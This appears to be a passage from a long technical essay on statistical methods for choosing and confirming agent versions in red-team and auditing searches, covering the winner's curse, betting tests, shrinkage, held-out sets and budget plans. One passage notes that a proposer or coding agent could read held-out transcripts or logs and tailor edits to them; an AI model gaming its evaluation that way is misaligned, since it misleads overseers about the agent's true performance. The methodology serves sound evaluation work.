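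A team does not know the gain in advance, but it can try several bet sizes at once. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts four accounts that bet 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of their wealth, and accepts the new version when the accounts' average wealth reaches the threshold. The average of several fair games is also fair, so the 5% limit still holds. The drawback is that if the other three accounts lose nearly everything, the best one has to reach about 80 to bring the average to 20.

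Against a well-defended target, the incumbent and the candidate rarely get different results. If the incumbent succeeds on 2% of tasks and the candidate on 4%, their results differ on only about 6% of tasks, and PACE would need about 1,200 tasks on average.

### Two sets of results

Shawn's experiments strongly support PACE. In each run of the loops with a planted harmful instruction, PACE accepted only the edit that removed the instruction. Accuracy rose by 57 points for the smaller model and 74 for the larger one, compared with 57 and 54 under the keep-the-higher rule. In the loops with no large gain to find, PACE accepted two edits in nine runs, both apparently false, while the keep-the-higher rule accepted about 148.

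In the planted-gain loops, an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as the betting test. The benefit there came from requiring strong evidence, and the betting test is only one way to do that.

In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang tested whether stricter rules lead to better final agents. The table shows the average held-out gain, in points, over eight searches with 16 reused questions.

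| Task and model size | Keep the higher | Exact paired test | Select, then confirm | Bayesian threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question classification, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Question classification, 7 billion | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| School maths, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

No stricter rule beat the keep-the-higher rule overall. Averaged over the four rows, the Bayesian threshold scored 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. The exact paired test scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question classification, where it accepted only 3 edits in 16 searches while the keep-the-higher rule accepted 41. The Bayesian threshold did worst on school maths, where its estimates came from a single pilot search.

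The pre-registered study did not include a betting test, but Hu and Tang had tried one with adjustable bets in earlier loops. With 16 questions, the test accepted no edits. With 64, it accepted no harmful edits on question classification. However, it ended 1.8 to 9.5 points below the keep-the-higher rule in three comparisons, each with three runs per rule.

### Why the results differ

The size of the available gains explains much of the difference. With a gain of 57 points, eight wins take only about 14 problems, and PACE found the planted improvement even with just 20. Shawn also planted a milder instruction, worth about 18 points. PACE then gained 14 points on average, while the keep-the-higher rule gained all 18, though 17% of the edits it accepted were false. Hu and Tang's question-classification loops reached their gains in several smaller steps, which a strict test on 16 questions would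 usually reject.

Reusing the questions probably matters too. Because the incumbent's score is inflated, the rule of keeping the higher-scoring version already rejects many candidates (lock-in). That leaves fewer harmful edits for a stricter rule to stop, but the stricter rule still blocks good ones.

Hu and Tang's results for single decisions fit this explanation. When they drew 16 fresh questions for each decision, the keep-the-higher rule lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian threshold raised it by 0.28 and PACE raised it by 0.02. The Bayesian rule did better mainly because it accepted a candidate in 8% of decisions instead of 44%, but more than half of the edits it accepted were still harmful. With 128 questions per decision, its advantage almost disappeared. The experiment did not isolate lock-in as the reason the advantage was missing from whole searches.

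Shawn mainly counts false acceptances, whereas Hu and Tang mainly compare the final agents. A rule can keep false acceptances low without producing better final agents.

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared the rules on newer models. Each search rewrote an agent's harness for 30 rounds, and they ran five searches in each of six settings, which paired three benchmarks with two models. On average, 46% of the edits accepted by the keep-the-higher rule were not improvements, compared with about 1% for PACE. The keep-the-higher rule still gained slightly more, 23.6 points against 22.4, and led in four of the six settings. Its progress was less steady, and in one setting accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak.

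Wang and colleagues report the best results for a stricter rule. SAGE ended with a higher score than the keep-the-higher rule in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. But 6.2 of those points came from comparing results task by task and penalizing losses, and only the other 2.5 came from adding a significance test. They don't report how much scores varied between repeated searches, so the size of any single difference is uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to favour the same rule in all 20 comparisons.

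A modest margin may be a good compromise. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a small Qwen model improve an already strong prompt, with 300 fresh items for each of 100 decisions. The table shows averages and totals over ten runs per margin.

| Margin | Average gain | Accepted edits that brought no gain | Runs in which accuracy fell by more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 points | 54 of 120 | 7 of 10 |
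| One standard error | 3.4 points | 9 of 39 | 0 of 10 |
| Two standard errors | 1.3 points | 4 of 12 | 0 of 10 |

A margin of one standard error prevented the declines with almost no loss of final accuracy. This result comes from only one task suite, but the setup resembles that of a red team that starts from a tuned agent and draws new tasks for each decision. A strict test makes more sense if the team expects large gains or if a bad acceptance would do serious harm. If the search reuses a small set of tasks, Hu and Tang's results give little reason to replace the keep-the-higher rule.

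### What the 5% limit leaves out

The 5% limit on false acceptances applies to one candidate, chosen before anyone sees its results on the test tasks. If a search picks the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates and then tests it on those same results, the chance of a false acceptance can be as high as 20%. The search can avoid this by testing the winner on new tasks. It can also divide the 5% by four, which raises PACE's threshold from 20 to 80 and the minimum number of straight wins needed for acceptance from eight to 11.

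Reusing tasks breaks the fair-coin assumption. Lock-in makes the test too strict, while tailoring edits to the tasks that failed makes false acceptances more likely. Hamm and Zhang measured the effect of tailoring in loops that kept whichever version scored higher on 60 reused items. The measured gain was too high by 6.8 points when the proposer was shown failures from those items, and by 4.6 points when it was shown failures from other items.

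Hamm and Zhang also prove that a search can reuse a hidden set if the proposer receives only a pass or fail result for each candidate. But for 20 candidates and up to five acceptances, their formula requires about 4,500 tasks to keep every measured gain within 10 points of the truth with 95% probability.

The limit also applies to each test separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates at 5% each may accept about five of them. Wu and colleagues instead limit the chance of any false acceptance in the whole search by giving each test only part of the 5%. In one of their schedules, test *k* gets 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). The tenth candidate must then pass at 0.045%, which would take 19 straight wins with PACE's bet. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar scheme but does not prove it safe when the proposer can adapt to the test.

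This protection is probably too strict for most agent searches. When Gao and colleagues tried two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, one never accepted an edit and the other accepted three in 30 searches. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with made-up effects, controlling false acceptances across the whole search instead of in each test cut the share of searches with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of edits with no effect, and the final result was worse in all four settings.

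Gao and colleagues propose limiting the expected share of accepted edits that are bad. Their rule gives later tests more room for error as the search accepts more edits. Searches using it gained 24.8 points on average, more than with either PACE or the keep-the-higher rule, and only 2.8% of the accepted edits were not improvements. The formal guarantee is much weaker than those results. With the settings they used, it allows the expected share of bad edits to reach 30%, and it counts an edit as bad only if it lowers the score by 10 points or more. It also assumes that the bias from reusing tasks stays below some limit, and teams have no established way to estimate that limit.

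Finally, a higher average can hide a loss on one kind of task. An auditing agent might get better at finding most hidden behaviours but stop finding one. In another of Hamm and Zhang's experiments, with six kinds of task, rules that checked only the average let accuracy on one kind fall by more than 20 points at some stage in 13 of 30 runs. This never happened in the 30 runs whose rules also required each kind to stay within 5 points of its starting score or its best score so far.

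Comparing a new version only with the current one on each kind of task is less safe, because small losses can add up over many replacements. Checking each kind of task separately also requires many episodes. Hamm and Zhang used 100 items per kind, but AuditBench has only four targets per behaviour, so an auditing team would have to run each target many times or group the behaviours into a few broad categories.

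## Correcting and confirming the winner's score

The final agent's score in the search log is usually too high, because the agent was chosen partly for that score. A team can correct the score by calculation, using results it already has, or test the agent again on tasks the search never used. Correcting the score needs few or no extra episodes, but it relies on a statistical model of how the winner was chosen, and such models suit a single round of candidates better than a whole search.

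### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the winner's curse is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with what the team knows about candidates in general. Under the normal model used earlier, this means pulling each score toward the group's average *m*, in proportion to the reliability *h*²:

shrunk score = *m* + *h*² × ( *Y* − *m* )

The shrunk score is the candidate's expected true success rate given all the scores. Because those scores also determine which candidate wins, choosing the winner adds no further bias. This holds only if the team has the right values for the average and the spread.

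Suppose eight candidates each run on 64 separate episodes at random and succeed 26, 29, 30, 32, 33, 35, 37 and 42 times. The calculation has five steps:

1. The average score is 33 out of 64, or 51.6%.
2. The variance of the eight scores is 61.4 squared points.
3. Noise alone would give a variance of *m*(1 − *m*) / 64, or 39.0.
4. The difference, 22.4, is the estimated variance of the true success rates, so the true spread is about 4.7 points.
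5. The reliability is 22.4 / 61.4 = 0.365, so the winner's score of 65.6% shrinks to 56.7%.

If the candidates all run on the same tasks, the third step should use half the variance of the difference between two candidates' scores. Hu and Tang point out that their pilot estimates subtracted too much noise because those estimates included the incumbent's error, which all the candidates share.

Eight candidates give only a rough estimate of the spread. The variance in the second step has a standard error of about half its size, so the reliability could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. A search can pool several rounds to get a better estimate. When Hu and Tang did this with 16 questions per candidate, the winners' average lead over their rounds came within 0.6 points of the held-out lead with shrinkage, compared with 5.0 points without it. Estimates from single runs were much less precise.

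Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, discusses a more general correction that doesn't require the true effects to be normally distributed. If *f* is the distribution of observed scores and *e* is the standard error of a score, then:

expected true rate = *Y* + *e*² × (slope of log *f* at *Y*)

When *f* is a normal curve, Tweedie's formula gives the same answer as the shrinkage formula. The two differ if, for example, a few catastrophic rewrites inflate the estimated spread. The shrinkage formula then shrinks the top scores too little, whereas Tweedie's formula depends only on the shape of the distribution near the winner's score. But estimating that shape takes far more candidates than most agent searches produce, so the shrinkage formula is usually the practical choice.

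### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every candidate has the same number of episodes and the same expected quality, shrinkage pulls all their scores toward the same average by the same proportion. The winner's reported score falls, but the ranking stays the same, so a better candidate that ranked lower because of an unlucky batch still loses. Hu and Tang prove that the ranking also stays the same when all the candidates share the incumbent's error.

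It can change the choice when candidates have different numbers of episodes, as they do after a race or when a search compares a new version with an old one that has run many times. Suppose candidates have an average success rate of 50% and a true spread of 5 points:

| Result | Raw score | Reliability | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 75.0% | 0.14 | 53% |
| 165 of 256 | 64.5% | 0.72 | 60% |

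The candidate with 16 episodes has the better raw score, but the other candidate is probably better. The 16-episode candidate still has about a 10% chance of being better, so it may be worth running more episodes on it before the search drops it.

Different prior expectations for the candidates can also change which one is chosen. With 16 episodes each, a candidate's score counts for only 14% of its estimate, and the rest comes from the prior expectation. If one proposer's candidates are on average 5 points better than another's, and a candidate from each gets the same score, the one from the better proposer is probably about 4 points better.

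### Intervals for a winner

*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of statistical methods for this problem, explains that the usual 95% interval, a score plus or minus about two standard errors, fails for a winner because of the winner's curse. If four equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors, the interval around the winner's score contains the true rate only 90% of the time. This falls to 78% with ten candidates and 8% with 100.

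Widening the interval somewhat doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated choosing the best of 50 equally good candidates on 500 shared tasks. The usual interval contained the true rate 49.3% of the time, and whenever it missed, it lay above the true rate. The intervals were already wider than the winner's score required, but they were centred on an inflated score.

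*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) corrects the estimate of the winner's true rate using the distribution its score would have across repeats in which the same candidate won. When errors are independent, this distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score, because the winner must score higher than the runner-up. The corrected estimate is the true rate for which the observed score is the median of this distribution, which makes the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low.

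The interval contains every true rate for which the observed score would fall in the middle 95% of the cut-off curve. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) uses the same construction to estimate how well a treatment works in whichever group of patients appeared to benefit most.

The next table applies the method to a winner that scored 65% with a standard error of 6.25 points, a typical error for 64 episodes.

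| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 65% | 53% to 77% |
| 55% | 64.5% | 48% to 77% |
| 63% | 53% | 0% to 75% |

The correction hardly matters when the winner has a clear lead, but with a lead of 2 points, the interval is too wide to be useful. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that these intervals can become infinitely wide when the top candidates are close, as they often will be in agent searches.

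Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that limits the width of the intervals but gives a weaker guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid's intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time across all repeats, but not necessarily among the repeats in which one particular candidate won. This is probably enough for a red team that mainly wants its reports to be right on average.

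Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add some randomness to the choice itself. They report that their method chooses almost as well as taking the top scorers and gives shorter intervals than earlier methods. A team would have to build the randomness into the search before picking a winner.

These methods suit a single choice from a fixed set, such as the candidates in one round. In a 20-round search, each winner affects which candidates the proposer writes next, so a valid correction would have to account for the whole sequence of choices.

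### SIREN: repeated splits after the search

Zhang and colleagues avoid modelling the search by starting after it has finished. Their method, SIREN, has five steps:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates from the search.
2. Run all of them on a separate pool of tasks.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, then calculate the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.
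4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.
5. Calculate an interval with a bootstrap, which reweights the tasks at random thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies.

The bootstrap reweights whole tasks because the same task may be used to choose the weights in one split and to measure performance in another. It doesn't rerun the search or any episodes.

The weights are proportional to exp(score / τ), where a smaller τ puts more weight on the top scorer. SIREN uses these smooth weights because, if the top scorer got all the weight, a tiny change in the scores could change the winner, and the bootstrap would underestimate the uncertainty. In simulations with two nearly equal candidates, nominal 95% intervals contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time when the top scorer got all the weight, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

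This makes the estimate harder to interpret, because it describes a rule that picks a candidate at random according to the weights, not the one agent a team would use. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and measured scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Two candidates with scores of 65% and 55% then get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, so the estimate is close to a plain average of the shortlist. With τ at 0.1, the weights would be 73% and 27%.

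The main experiments covered maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, in 176 combinations of subject, search method, model and budget. SIREN's estimates differed from a reference value by 0.24 points on average, compared with 1.85 for reporting the highest score. But the reference was the expected score of SIREN's own weighted rule, so some of the highest score's larger error is the difference between a shortlist's best candidate and its average.

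Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and also compare each method with its own target. By that measure, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the highest score. Both methods were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether the search had improved on the default. They calculated these targets from the same table of results as the estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate either method would be on new questions.

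The SIREN simulations are more informative because the true success rates are known. With 500 tasks and equally good candidates, the highest score exceeded the true success rate by 1.5 points with three candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. SIREN's error was at most 0.4 points. When two equally good systems were compared by their highest scores, the one that had tried 50 candidates came out ahead of the one that had tried three 94% of the time.

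They also checked SIREN's estimate against new questions, but only for one model and one subject. They reran the whole search 20 times, and the estimate averaged 0.66 points above the weighted rule's score on questions that neither the search nor SIREN had used. That is close, but a single setting is weak evidence about agents.

SIREN's guarantees assume that the pool is separate from the search's tasks, that the tasks are independent, and that the pool is large compared with the shortlist. The guarantees apply to the shortlist from one finished search, not to what another search would find.

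A plain held-out test is probably the better use of episodes for a red team that wants to know how good one agent is. Running ten candidates on 64 tasks takes 640 episodes, which could instead test the starting and final agents on 320 tasks each. If the two agents' results differ on 30% of tasks, the measured gain would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Testing on tasks the search never used

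The simplest remedy is to run the starting agent and the final agent on the same set of tasks that the search didn't use, called an audit set here. The final agent's luck during the search doesn't affect its results on these tasks, so the measured gain isn't biased by selection. The starting agent has to be run again because its original score may have been too high or too low.

Hu and Tang compared this with the search's own report and with shrinkage. They took the version each loop was using after 19 rounds, estimated its gain over the starting instruction in several ways, and compared the estimates with its gain on 300 other questions. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in points.

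| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | 16 questions in the search | 64 questions | 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search's own report | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit on 16 questions | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit on 64 questions | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit on 128 questions | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

For a loop that used 16 questions, auditing on 64 unused ones cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop used to score candidates. The audited gain was also more accurate than the gain reported by a loop that used 64 questions throughout, which needed four times as many evaluations.

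Shrinkage reduced the average bias from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the average error for individual combinations of model and task still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It overcorrected on question classification, where the first accepted edits brought large real gains, and undercorrected on the other tasks because reusing the questions had inflated all the candidates' scores together. Shrinkage uses only the differences between candidates, so it can't detect an error they share.

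An audit removes the bias but leaves random error. The typical error was 5.7 points, almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in those loops. About a fifth of that error's variance comes from the 300 comparison questions, so the audit was slightly more accurate than the table indicates. For agents whose results differ on 30% of tasks, the standard error of the gain is 6.8 points with 64 tasks and 3.4 points with 256.

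A small audit is also less useful when the search has used many tasks. With 256 questions, the search's own score for the winner had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-question audit. But the search's score was still 1.8 points too high on average, and an audit doesn't require assuming that this bias is small. A team with a large selection set should therefore have a large audit set too.

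### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out score is unbiased only if the held-out results did not influence the team's choice of agent. Suppose a team runs ten searches, tests each final agent on the same 64 held-out tasks and publishes the best result. If the agents are all equally good, with success rates around 50%, the winner's curse will make the published score about 10 points too high on average, even though no search used those tasks.

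Transcripts can influence a search more than scores do. A proposer can learn little about what to change from a score of 40 out of 64, but it can see from a transcript exactly how a particular target responded. It can then add an instruction to the next version that fits that target and few others. The same thing happens if a researcher reads the held-out failures and then edits the proposer's instructions, or if a coding agent finds the held-out results in a log.

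It therefore helps to keep three separate sets of tasks: one whose transcripts the proposer can read, one for choosing between candidates, and one for the final test. Hu and Tang did this in their pre-registered study, where the proposer saw failures only from a separate pool of 256 questions. The final set should be stored where the proposer can't access it, because a proposer that is only told not to look could easily do so by accident.

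The sets can also overlap without anyone noticing. Hu and Tang split their questions by ID number, but later found that 12 held-out questions had exactly the same text as questions in the pool. Of 144 runs on that task, 58 had used at least one of the 12, but no run had more than two among its 600 held-out questions. Removing all 12 didn't change the conclusions.

Overlap could matter more in auditing, where a new model may have a hidden behaviour that already appeared in the search. To test whether its auditor can find unfamiliar behaviours, a team should keep every model with certain behaviours out of the search. In AuditBench, setting aside four of the 14 behaviours would reserve 16 targets for the final test.

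### Reusing a held-out set more safely

Two methods from 2015 reveal less about a held-out set so that it can be queried more times. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which teams submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder reports a new score, rounded, only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so a competitor can't learn from small, lucky improvements.

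Dwork and colleagues developed the reusable holdout, which compares a model's score on the development data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the method returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The noise makes it hard to work out how individual examples affected the result, and the method limits how often it returns these noisy scores.

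Both methods need far more tasks than most agent searches have. A worst-case calculation shows why. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that the held-out scores of all its candidates are within 10 points of their true success rates. For this calculation, the team counts every candidate the proposer could write in response to every possible sequence of feedback, then applies Hoeffding's inequality to all of them.

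| How the team uses the held-out set | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Test one agent once | 185 |
| Test 20 candidates, all written before any held-out result | 335 |
| Test 20 candidates in turn, with Ladder feedback in steps of 5 points | about 1,500 |
| Test 20 candidates in turn, with exact scores as feedback | about 8,800 |
| Use a new set for each of the 20 candidates | about 6,700 in total |

(These figures are for success rates. With the same inequality, a gain between two versions needs about four times as many tasks.)

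Ladder feedback greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, but 1,500 tasks is still well beyond most attack searches and impossible for AuditBench. If the proposer sees exact scores, the guarantee requires more tasks than using a new set each time would. Ordinary proposers don't exploit feedback as fully as the worst case assumes, so the real bias will usually be smaller. But a team with 64 held-out tasks can't rely on either guarantee.

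The reusable holdout has a similar problem with small sets. With 64 tasks in each set and a 50% success rate, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 8.8 points. The threshold would have to be about 18 points to avoid frequent false alarms, so the method would usually miss an overstatement of 10 points.

A small held-out set is therefore best used once, at the end. If a team needs to check progress halfway through, it can set aside a second group of tasks and stop treating them as held-out after the check. It should also decide beforehand what to do if the final score is disappointing. If it resumes the search and tests the next agent on the same tasks, it is using them to choose between agents, which biases the final score again.

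### What to report

Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection. For an attack or auditing search, a useful report would include:

- the success rates of the starting and final agents on the same held-out tasks, and the gain with a 95% interval
- the gain shown by the search's own score, so that readers can see the overstatement
- the number of candidates tried, including those from searches the team abandoned
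- the number of episodes used for the search and for the final test
- how often anyone had used the held-out tasks before, and whether the proposer could read their transcripts

For example, suppose the starting agent succeeds on 115 of 256 held-out tasks and the final agent on 141. The final agent succeeds on 52 tasks where the starting agent fails, and fails on 26 where the starting agent succeeds. The gain is 10.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 16.8. If the search's own score showed a gain of 19 points, it overstated the gain by an estimated amount of about 9 points.

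The number of candidates matters most when a reader has only the search score. A gain of 15 points on 16 episodes is weak evidence if it came from the only candidate a team tried, and much weaker if it was the best of 80. A held-out gain doesn't need a correction for the number of candidates if the team used the held-out set only once. The number is still useful for comparing search methods, because it reflects how much work went into finding the agent.

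The interval covers neither run-to-run variance nor the judge's errors, which the held-out test shares with the search.

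## A search planned from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to improve an auditing agent and can run about 3,000 episodes. The agent finds the hidden behaviour in 50% of episodes. A model can write as many candidate versions as the team wants, and their true success rates also average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any two versions get different results on 30% of tasks.

The case is invented, but a spread of 5 points is realistic. Hu and Tang measured spreads of 0.6 to 9.5 points within a round. The calculations treat the candidates as independent. A real search builds on earlier versions, so gains can add up over the rounds, but related candidates also offer less variety to choose from.

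### Plan A: one small batch for every candidate

Plan A runs 187 candidates on 16 episodes each, which takes 2,992 episodes, and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's-curse formula gives the result:

1. As in the earlier example with the same spread and batch size, the scores have a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and 25/181 of any lead is real.
2. The highest of 187 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.72 standard deviations above the mean.
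3. The winner therefore appears to lead by 2.72 × 13.5, or about 37 points, of which about 5 are real.

The team would report a success rate of 87% for an agent that really succeeds about 55% of the time. (The 2.72 comes from a formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give for the expected maximum of *n* draws: (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.)

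### Plan B: a first look, a race and a final test

Plan B tries fewer candidates and keeps a fifth of the budget for a final test.

| Stage | What runs | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise check | The starting agent, ten times on the same 16 tasks | 160 |
| First look | 100 candidates on 12 of those tasks | 1,200 |
| Race | The best 16 candidates on new tasks, with half dropping out each round | 1,024 |
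| Final comparison | The winner and the starting agent on 300 unused tasks | 600 |

The noise check can show that the other stages need changing, although it doesn't help find a better agent. For example, if two runs of the same agent disagree on 40% of tasks, the final comparison needs more than 300 tasks.

For the first look and the race, the calculation uses the same noise per episode as Plan A. This is cautious, because running all the candidates on the same tasks cancels some of the noise.

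1. With 12 episodes, each score has a variance of 208. Adding the true variance of 25 gives 233, a standard deviation of 15.3 points.
2. The best 16 of 100 scores are on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 23 points.
3. Only 25/233 of that lead is real, so the 16 survivors are truly about 2.5 points better than the average candidate.
4. The first look separates the candidates so weakly that the survivors still have a true spread of about 4.8 points, or a variance of 23.
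5. If the race divided its episodes equally, each survivor would get 64, for a noise variance of 39. The total variance would be 62, a standard deviation of 7.9 points.
6. The best of 16 appears to lead by 1.77 × 7.9, or 13.9 points, of which 23/62 is real. That is another 5.1 points.

The winner is therefore about 2.5 + 5.1 = 7.6 points better than the starting agent. Halving the field gives the two finalists 240 episodes each instead of 64, which should add nearly a point. If we also account for the noise that shared tasks cancel, the gain would be about 9 points, but sharing tasks would also raise Plan A's gain from 5 points to about 6.

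In the final comparison, the standard error of the measured gain is:

√( (0.30 − 0.076²) / 300 ) = 3.1 points

The 95% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate. The measured gain has no selection bias, as long as the team reports the result whatever it is.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 187 | 100 |
| Episodes used to choose the winner | 2,992 | 2,224 |
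| True gain | 5 points | 7 to 8 points |
| Reported gain, on average | 37 points | 7 to 8 points |
| Reported gain if all candidates equal the starting agent | 34 points | 0 points |

Plan B finds a better agent with fewer episodes because it stops running most candidates after 12 tasks. But its final test is still fairly weak. If the true gain is 7.6 points, the interval lies entirely above zero only about two thirds of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 400 tasks. The team could decide in advance to adopt the new agent only if its measured gain exceeds one standard error. It would then adopt the agent 93% of the time if the true gain is 7.6 points, and 16% of the time if there is none.

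### Evidence for re-testing in stages

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) recommends a similar design. The paper examines searches for programs that chain language-model calls to solve competition maths problems. Such searches typically score each program on about 100 questions, counting repeats. The chosen programs scored more than 10 points lower on the test problems than on the validation problems. Simple majority voting scored about 5 points lower, probably because the test problems were harder.

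When they re-scored the best 20% of candidates on a larger set of questions, even random sampling of programs found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. They estimate that this costs half as much as scoring every candidate on the larger set, and advise using at least 300 questions for the final score.

The race doesn't need to include every candidate either. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, racing only the 30 most promising candidates brought most of the improvement that came from racing all of them.

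Re-testing a few leaders at the end may not be enough to repair Plan A. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested something similar in a simulated laboratory, where language models divided 60 noisy measurements between new candidates and repeats. One model used only 14% of its measurements for repeats and often picked a candidate it had measured once. Replacing its last round with re-tests of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of the loss from picking the wrong one.

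Three other models made the opposite mistake, using 75% to 94% of their measurements for repeats. In that simulation, all five models picked worse candidates than a simple fixed rule did. Fixing the split between stages in advance is therefore safer than letting a coding agent decide as it goes.

### If tasks are scarce

Plan B needs 556 different tasks, about ten times as many as the 56 targets in AuditBench. A team with only those targets would have to run each one many times. Suppose it keeps 28 for the final comparison and runs both agents about 11 times on each. If 0.25 of the 0.30 variance comes from differences between repeats, the standard error becomes:

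√( (0.05 + 0.25 / 10.7) / 28 ) = 5.1 points

The interval widens from 6 to 10 points either side, with the same number of episodes. It would be wider still if the agents' results were similar on targets that share a behaviour.

### A tenth of the budget

With 300 episodes, Plan A could test 18 candidates. The actual gain would be about 3.4 points, but the reported gain would be 24. Scaling Plan B down to 300 episodes would leave 30 tasks for the final comparison, which would measure the gain only to within 20 points either way.

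As a compromise, the team could run eight candidates on 20 tasks each, then compare the winner with the starting agent on 70 new tasks. The expected gain is about 3 points, but the interval would extend 13 points either side, so the team would almost certainly not learn whether the new agent is better.

I would not search with this budget. The team can instead write one ambitious edit by hand and compare it with the starting agent on 150 tasks, which would detect a gain of about 12 points 80% of the time.

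### A 2% success rate

At a 2% success rate, the spread can't stay at 5 points, because no rate can be below 0%. Suppose instead that 99 candidates succeed on 2% of tasks and one succeeds on 10%. After the first look, about 78 of the 100 have no successes. The good candidate is left out of the race about 40% of the time, either because it has no successes or because it has one and loses the tie-break with the many others that also have one.

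The same 1,200 episodes could cover 30 candidates on 40 tasks each. This cuts the chance that a candidate with a 10% success rate has no successes from 28% to 1.5%, but a pool of 30 is less likely to contain such a candidate. Switching to a graded score is better, if the team has checked that agents with higher partial scores also succeed more often.

The final comparison on 300 tasks can confirm an improvement from 2% to 10%, but it can't reliably confirm one from 2% to 4%. If the team has no graded score and expects only to double the success rate, it should not search. People should also check every apparent success for judge errors.

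### Candidates that differ by 20 points

If the candidates' true scores have a spread of 20 points, 16 episodes per candidate are enough, because 72% of the variance in the measured scores comes from real differences between candidates. The team can try 20 candidates on 16 tasks each, then run both the winner and the starting agent on 100 new tasks to compare them, for a total of 520 episodes.

The formula gives a true gain of about 32 points and an apparent gain of 44. Both figures are rough, because the normal model becomes inaccurate as success rates approach 100%. Versions this different would also get different results on more tasks. If their results differ on 40% of tasks, the final comparison measures the gain to within about 11 points.

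The race is unnecessary here. Before using the remaining episodes, the team should read transcripts to check that the gain doesn't come from a flaw in the scoring. It can then start a second round from the winner, with a new set of tasks for the final comparison.

### No real gains

Plan A's reported gain averages 37 points when some candidates really are better than the starting agent and 34 points when every candidate is exactly as good as the starting agent, so it is almost no help in judging whether the search worked. In the second case, Plan B's reported gain averages zero, and its interval lies entirely above zero in only about one search in 40.

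Under Plan B, though, the team can't detect the problem early. In the cautious calculation, the variance of the 100 first-look scores would be 208 if the candidates didn't really differ and 233 if their true scores had a spread of 5 points. A variance estimated from 100 candidates is typically off by about 30, so the team can't tell these cases apart until the final comparison.

Both plans do worse if most edits do harm. If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the starting agent, each plan's true gain falls by 5 points. Plan A then has no true gain, though its reported gain is still about 32 points, and Plan B has a true gain of about 2.6 points.

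A search that starts from a tuned agent may find little real improvement, even when the reported gain is large. When Hu and Tang restarted the prompt optimizer GEPA from its own best program, with 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A team that has already made the obvious improvements should first test a few very different designs by hand, and search only if one shows a clear gain.

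### Whether repeated runs would be cheaper

Even a search that works may be a poor use of episodes if the team will run the agent only a few times. If the team plans to audit 20 models, it could instead use 3,000 episodes to run the existing agent 150 more times on each model. Far fewer extra runs would probably be enough, although repeats don't help with a behaviour that the agent always misses.

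Wang and colleagues found that repeated attempts beat evolved harnesses on command-line tasks for the same budget. Repeated attempts are less convenient in auditing, because someone has to decide which of the agent's conflicting findings to believe. Searching for a better harness makes more sense if the agent will run on hundreds of models, since each later audit benefits without extra runs.

### Warning signs in a search log

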